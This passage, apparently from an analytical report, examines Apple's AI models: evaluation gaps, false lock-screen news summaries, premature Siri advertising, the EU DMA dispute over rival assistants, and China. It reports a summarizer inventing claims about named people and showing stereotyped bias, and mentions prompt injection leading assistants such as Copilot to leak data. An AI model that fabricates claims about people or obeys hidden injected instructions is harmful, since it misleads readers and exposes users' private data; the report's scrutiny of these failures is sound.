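| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% |

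The improvement in AFM 3 Cloud is large, but the table compares AFM 3 only with Apple's earlier models, not with rivals'. The graders also judged truthfulness, but Apple does not report those scores separately, so it is unclear whether the graders preferred the new answers because they were more accurate or better written.

In the post, Apple gives no safety figures and says only that its latest models "show significant progress" in following its Responsible AI approach. Apple had published more in its 2024 technical report, for which human graders counted harmful responses to hostile prompts. It reported rates below 10% for its own models and higher rates for every rival it tested. Apple wrote and ran that test itself, but readers could see the results and dispute them.

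Apple promised a technical report on AFM 3 with updated evaluations "later this summer", but does not appear to have published one. Developers usually describe a model's abilities and limits in a model card. In late October, Simon found none for AFM 3 Core Advanced and had to assemble one from outside measurements.

The missing results matter most for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which Apple built to use tools and whose quality Subramanya described as "similar to Gemini frontier models". A useful report would give the rate of harmful answers for each language. It would also give the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer. For Cloud Pro, it should also show how often hidden instructions in an email or web page lead the model to take an action the user did not want. Apple may well have these figures already, and publishing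 them would partly fulfil its promise to the White House to report publicly.

### The false news summaries

Apple Intelligence can condense multiple notifications from one app into a short summary on the lock screen. In December 2024, days after the feature reached British iPhones, it combined several BBC News alerts and falsely told users that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The rest of the summary, on Syria and South Korea, was accurate, which made the false part more believable. The summary also appeared beside the BBC's logo, as if the BBC had reported it.

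The BBC complained to Apple. An earlier summary of New York Times alerts had also wrongly reported the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, asked Apple to withdraw the feature. Another summary of BBC alerts named Luke Littler the world darts champion before he had played the final. In early January 2025, Apple said it would label the summaries more clearly.

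A label would not have corrected errors in the summaries, and Apple soon went further. In iOS 18.3, released that month, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicized the remaining ones. It brought news summaries back later in 2025 as an option, with a warning that they could change the meaning of a headline. This is better, but readers still have to check the summary against the original, which is work the feature was supposed to save them.

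Apple should have caught the problem under its principle of designing with care. Its harmful-content filters probably could not have caught it, because "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" is an ordinary news sentence, and a filter would have to compare it with the original alerts to find the error. Apple had people rate sample summaries before the launch, but average ratings can hide rare, serious mistakes. If one summary in a thousand were false and ten million phones each showed five a day, users would receive 50,000 false summaries daily. Apple needed a separate test that used stacks of several unrelated breaking-news alerts and counted every invented claim about a named person as a failure.

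In early 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, reported on bias in more than 10,000 summaries by Apple's model. The model mentioned people's ethnicity less often when they were white, and when a text was ambiguous, it tended to resolve the ambiguity with a stereotype. The researchers tested the generation before AFM 3, so Apple may have improved on this since. The problem falls under the principle of representing users without stereotypes. Apple could test for it by changing only the person's ethnicity or gender in a story and comparing the summaries.

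### The Siri that Apple advertised too early

In June 2024, Apple demonstrated a more personal Siri with several of the abilities that Siri AI now has. That September, it used the feature to advertise the iPhone 16, although customers could not yet use it. In one commercial, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man she had met at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri answered. In March 2025, Apple said the work would take longer than it had thought and withdrew the commercial. Federighi later said Apple had a working version that was not reliable enough to release.

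The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, examined the claims and published its findings in April 2025. Apple's website had placed the words "available now" above a group of features that included the new Siri. The watchdog concluded that this wrongly implied buyers would get all of them with the new phone, and that the footnotes were not clear enough to correct the impression. It cannot impose fines, but it recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow it.

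Buyers sued Apple in March 2025, arguing that they had bought phones, or paid more for them, because of features that did not exist. Apple reportedly agreed in May 2026 to settle for $250 million. It released the rebuilt assistant to the public in September 2026, two years after the commercial.

None of Apple's four principles directly covers advertising. Apple's quality testing seems to have worked, since the company held back an assistant that would have made mistakes with people's messages and calendars. But Apple had already used a demonstration of the assistant to sell phones. It could have prevented this by barring its marketing department from advertising an AI feature until the version customers would receive had passed its reliability tests.

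## The dispute with the European Union over Siri

iPhone and iPad owners in the European Union did not get Siri AI in September. Apple blames the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, which makes the largest platforms open their systems to competitors. The European Commission, which enforces the law, says that Apple is free to release Siri AI as soon as it complies.

### What Apple must offer a rival assistant

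The DMA applies to gatekeepers, companies whose platforms are an important route between businesses and users. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, Apple is a gatekeeper for four services: the App Store, the Safari browser, and the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad. The interoperability duty in Article 6(7) requires Apple to give outside developers free access to the same operating-system features that its own products use.

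Suppose someone asks Siri AI to tell Maria they are running late, and Siri finds the right conversation, writes a message and sends it. If that person would rather use ChatGPT and agrees to give it access, Apple must let ChatGPT read and send messages as effectively as Siri does. Letting ChatGPT write the text but making the user paste it into Messages would probably not meet this requirement. Apple's duty covers access to the phone, so the quality of the message would still depend on ChatGPT.

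Apple may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop outside access from compromising the integrity of its system, if it can justify them. It could probably require every assistant, including Siri, to ask before sending a message, but it can't exclude rivals just because they aren't Apple. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the European Commission's decisions, quotes an earlier ruling on how iPhones must work with other companies' watches and headphones. In that ruling, the Commission rejected Apple's distrust of outsiders as a justification because nobody else can verify it. The Commission also wrote that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as separate justifications but settled on integrity alone. Apple's privacy arguments may therefore carry less weight in law than with the public. Apple has challenged the ruling in court.

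A gatekeeper that breaks the DMA risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated violations. Apple's sales in its 2025 financial year were about $416 billion, so the maximum fine for a first violation would be more than $40 billion. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million over its App Store rules.

Macs are unaffected because the Commission has not designated macOS. Apple said in June that EU customers would get Siri AI on Macs and its Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones, or on Apple Watches, which need a paired iPhone that has it.

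### The two delays

Apple first withheld AI features from the EU in June 2024, less than two weeks after it announced Apple Intelligence. It said the DMA's interoperability rules could force it to weaken its products' privacy and security. The law had not changed by the time Apple Intelligence reached EU iPhones and iPads at the end of March 2025, about five months after its US release.

Stan (2026) noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that the new delay came without a timeline. Apple announced the delay on June 8, the same day it announced Siri AI. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators wanted it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control of other apps "without the essential protections".

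Apple's alternative was the Trusted System Agent, a layer of software between rival assistants and the phone. A rival assistant would pass the user's request to Apple's agent, which would decide what information to release and which actions to allow. If someone asked ChatGPT to send Maria the address of a restaurant, the agent might find the address in an email without giving ChatGPT the whole mailbox. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this and every other proposal the company made.

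The Commission answered the next day. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" because nothing in the DMA prohibits new products. Regnier said Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption. He argued that granting it would have denied other AI agents an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

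Both sides seem to be describing the same plan, in which Apple would have launched Siri AI while rivals waited for some or all of the access that the law gives them. Legally, that is an exemption. The DMA allows a few exceptions, such as for public security or when compliance threatens a company's economic viability in the EU, but an unfinished product does not obviously fit any of them. Regnier's answer was also incomplete. The law permits Apple to launch Siri AI only if rivals get access, so launching on Apple's terms would have exposed it to a fine.

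The two sides also disagree about how detailed Apple's proposal was. Gruber (2026), a commentator sympathetic to Apple, quoted a *Financial Times* report that Apple first proposed the idea in November 2025 and wanted assurances before building it. A Commission official told the newspaper that Apple had offered only a general concept. By Gruber's account, Apple sent a team with engineers to Brussels and did not want to spend up to two years on a system that the Commission might then reject. Gruber found Apple more credible because it spoke on the record while the official was anonymous. But the European Commission has since made the same claim publicly, writing that Apple "did not develop a concrete proposal" that would comply. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, observed that the Commission's published account is rather different from the one Apple has repeated since June. Apple could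 help settle the point by publishing what it gave the Commission.

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the dispute with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, in a video call on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). The tone has improved since then, but EU iPhones still lacked Siri AI in the autumn. On October 13, Apple introduced HomeView, a tablet with a speaker, and said in the small print that it would not sell the device in the EU. *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026) reported one new sentence from Apple on Siri AI, saying that the company was working constructively with the EU on a way forward. Neither side appears to have announced an agreement or a launch date since.

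### How strong Apple's security argument is

Apple's warning that hidden instructions can hijack an assistant is well founded. In a filing to the Commission in May, Apple (2026) cited security researchers who had shown that such an attack could make Microsoft's Copilot leak a user's personal data. It also cited a report that overly broad default permissions on Google's Vertex AI platform could give a compromised model access to a customer's data.

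These cases are a good argument for restricting every assistant, including Apple's. The weaknesses were in Microsoft's and Google's own products, and both are established companies. Apple has not shown that Siri AI resists hidden instructions any better.

Apple's case is stronger on dishonest developers, who could build an assistant to collect people's messages. Apple warned in its filing that even a simple game could ask for continuous use of the microphone or control of other apps. It also argued that asking for consent is a weak safeguard because people can't easily judge the combined effect of lasting permissions they have given to several apps. Apple is probably right that consent is weak, since people sometimes tap "Allow" just to get rid of a pop-up.

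The Commission can reasonably ask why the safeguards that protect people from Siri's mistakes would not also work for rival assistants, since many of them would. The iPhone could make any assistant, whoever built it, ask the user before it sends a message or spends money. It could also hide passwords and banking apps from all assistants and show users a record of what each one did.

Protecting data after it leaves the phone is harder. An iPhone can verify a Private Cloud Compute server before sending it data, but a rival's servers may offer no such check. EU privacy law still applies to those companies, but it is mostly enforced after harm has occurred. Apple could ask rivals that want the deepest access to make their servers verifiable in a comparable way. The Commission would have to agree that this was necessary and proportionate, however, and smaller developers might be unable to afford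 it.

The Trusted System Agent would have the advantage of reducing how much data leaves the phone, but it would also make every rival depend on Apple's software. If the agent misinterpreted a request or left out a useful email, a ChatGPT user would probably blame ChatGPT. A fair version would send Siri's own requests through the same agent under the same rules, so that Apple had a reason to make it work well. Apple has said that rivals would get the same features and capabilities as Siri AI, but not that Siri would use the agent.

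Apple already lets other companies' assistants view the screen and control apps on the Mac once the user gives permission, which complicates its argument. Apple would answer that the Mac is a poor model for the iPhone. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, told a US court in 2021 that the Mac had more malware than Apple found acceptable.

### What the Commission decided for Android

On July 16, 2026, the Commission used the same article of the DMA to tell Google how to open Android to rival AI assistants. The decision is the best available evidence of what the Commission would accept on an iPhone, though it does not bind Apple.

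The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must share, subject to the user's consent. They include responding to a spoken wake word, using what is on the screen, acting inside other apps and running in the background. For five of the most sensitive, Google may admit only assistants that meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity:

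- carrying out tasks by operating other apps' screens
- taking actions that other apps have made available to assistants
- changing system settings
- searching the data that apps store on the device
- using the user's context to make suggestions

Google and independent third parties will certify the assistants, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks. Google may temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm, according to *Keeping the Gate*.

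This partly answers Apple's complaint in May that the Commission's draft reduced protection to "only user consent". It also weakens Apple's claim that the DMA requires access without essential protections, at least as the Commission now applies the law. Apple also objected to outside certifiers, arguing that nobody would know whom to hold responsible if a certified app caused harm. That concern is fair, but the Commission could address it by specifying each party's liability.

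*Keeping the Gate* criticizes the decision for giving Google too much discretion. Google will help decide which of its competitors get the most valuable features, using criteria as vague as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The Commission had denied Apple this kind of discretion in its ruling on watches and headphones. According to the paper, the Commission probably treated the two cases differently because it considers AI agents riskier than headphones. If so, Apple has a good case for similar vetting powers on the iPhone.

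The timetables are also closer than Regnier's comments suggest.

| | Google's obligations on Android | Apple's proposal for the iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| How rivals get access | Through 11 Android features, with user consent | Through the Trusted System Agent |
| When they get it | By August 1, 2027 for most features; by August 1, 2028 for several wake words at once | Gradually, over 18 months |
| The company's own assistant in the meantime | Gemini remains available | Siri AI would launch immediately |
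| Is the timetable binding? | Yes | Apple offered a plan for software it had not built |

Google's main deadline falls 18 months after the Commission opened the proceedings, and Google can keep offering Gemini while it builds the required access. In practice, this is much the same as what Apple wanted. The Commission can reply that it has not excused Google from anything, since a decision of this kind does not rule on whether a company has complied.

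The best solution is probably a similar decision for the iPhone, with deadlines that Apple could not change and certification for the most sensitive features. The DMA lets a gatekeeper submit its planned measures to the Commission for assessment, although the Commission can decline to assess them. Apple may not want a settlement on these terms. It told the Commission in May that applying the draft Android measures to iPhones would be "fundamentally incompatible" with its approach to product design. Gruber doubts that Apple would ever accept some of them, such as letting rival assistants run in the background without restriction.

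### Whether Apple is using the delay as leverage

Some commentators suspect that Apple withholds features to turn Europeans against the DMA. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* that critics saw a deliberate strategy to pressure the EU. Nicolas also described Apple's press release as unusually sharp. The critics are inferring Apple's motives, which no public document confirms.

Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Apple named the DMA in its headline and told customers that regulators had refused to engage constructively. European officials then received hundreds of emails accusing Brussels of depriving people of new technology, and one spokesperson received death threats, according to the *Financial Times*. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, a commentary from June, relayed a journalist's account that Apple had no engineers working on opening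 Siri AI to competitors. If that is true, Apple was presumably not in a hurry to launch in the EU.

But the delay also hurts Apple, because Siri AI is one of its main reasons for people to buy a new iPhone, and Apple can't use it to sell iPhones in 27 countries. Apple had also raised the Trusted System Agent with the Commission about seven months before it complained in public. Apple may sincerely believe the access is dangerous and still welcome the public anger at Brussels.

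### Apple's lobbying on the DMA and the AI Act

On September 24, 2025, Apple published a statement on the DMA's effects on EU users. In it, Apple called for the EU to repeal the law, as an Ars Technica report listed in Feedbagel's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU for iOS 27 and iPadOS 27* put it, and to replace it with a more suitable one. The Commission was due to finish its first review of the DMA by May 3, 2026. It may still propose changes, but the interoperability duty remained in force in July, when the Commission applied it to Google.

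Apple has declared lobbying costs of around €7 million a year in the EU's transparency register. Companies estimate these figures themselves, and the total does not separate out spending on AI. In its 38-page May filing to the Commission, Apple opposed the Android measures while acknowledging that they had no legal effect on it. It objected largely because the same reading of Article 6(7) could later apply to iPhones.

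In that filing, Apple argued the article covers only features that a gatekeeper already uses for its own services, so the Commission can't order it to invent new ones. Apple wanted gatekeepers to be free to choose different safeguards to suit their systems. It also accused the Commission of letting competitors use technology that others had spent billions of dollars developing. That complaint has little to do with users' safety, and it suggests Apple would object to parts of the Android decision even if every rival assistant were perfectly secure.

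Apple cited the AI Act in arguing against the DMA. It said the draft would force Google to open its on-device models to developers who disregard safety, which could conflict with Google's duties under the AI Act. Apple also called for the EU's data protection and cybersecurity bodies to take part. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a paper from a network of free-market think tanks, similarly argues that another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, favors limiting access to what is strictly necessary, while the DMA requires broad access.

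Apple cites the AI Act in its filing, but that does not mean it supports the act, and it does not say there whether the EU should tighten or relax it. In 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, called for a pause in applying the act. Membership alone does not show that Apple pushed for the pause.

### How China compares

In China, the obstacle is government control over AI. Companies need regulators' approval to offer generative AI to the public and must keep out content that the state prohibits. In practice, foreign companies also need a Chinese partner. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones sold in China. Bloomberg reported that month that Alibaba's software would also filter the output of Apple's own models to satisfy the government. Apple has not confirmed that arrangement.

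Apple's earlier concessions in China are better documented. Since 2018, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government has operated iCloud for customers in mainland China, and Apple stores the encryption keys for their data there. Apple has also removed apps from its Chinese store on the national government's orders, including WhatsApp in 2024. Apple said then that it must obey the laws of the countries where it operates, even when it disagrees with them.

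Apple obeys the law in the EU too, by withholding Siri AI, but it has not campaigned against China's AI rules as it has against the DMA. It has more to lose in China, which is both a major market and the place where its suppliers assemble most iPhones. Its concessions have not yet brought Siri AI to Chinese customers. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* reported in June 2026 that neither the assistant nor the new Apple Intelligence features would be available in China.
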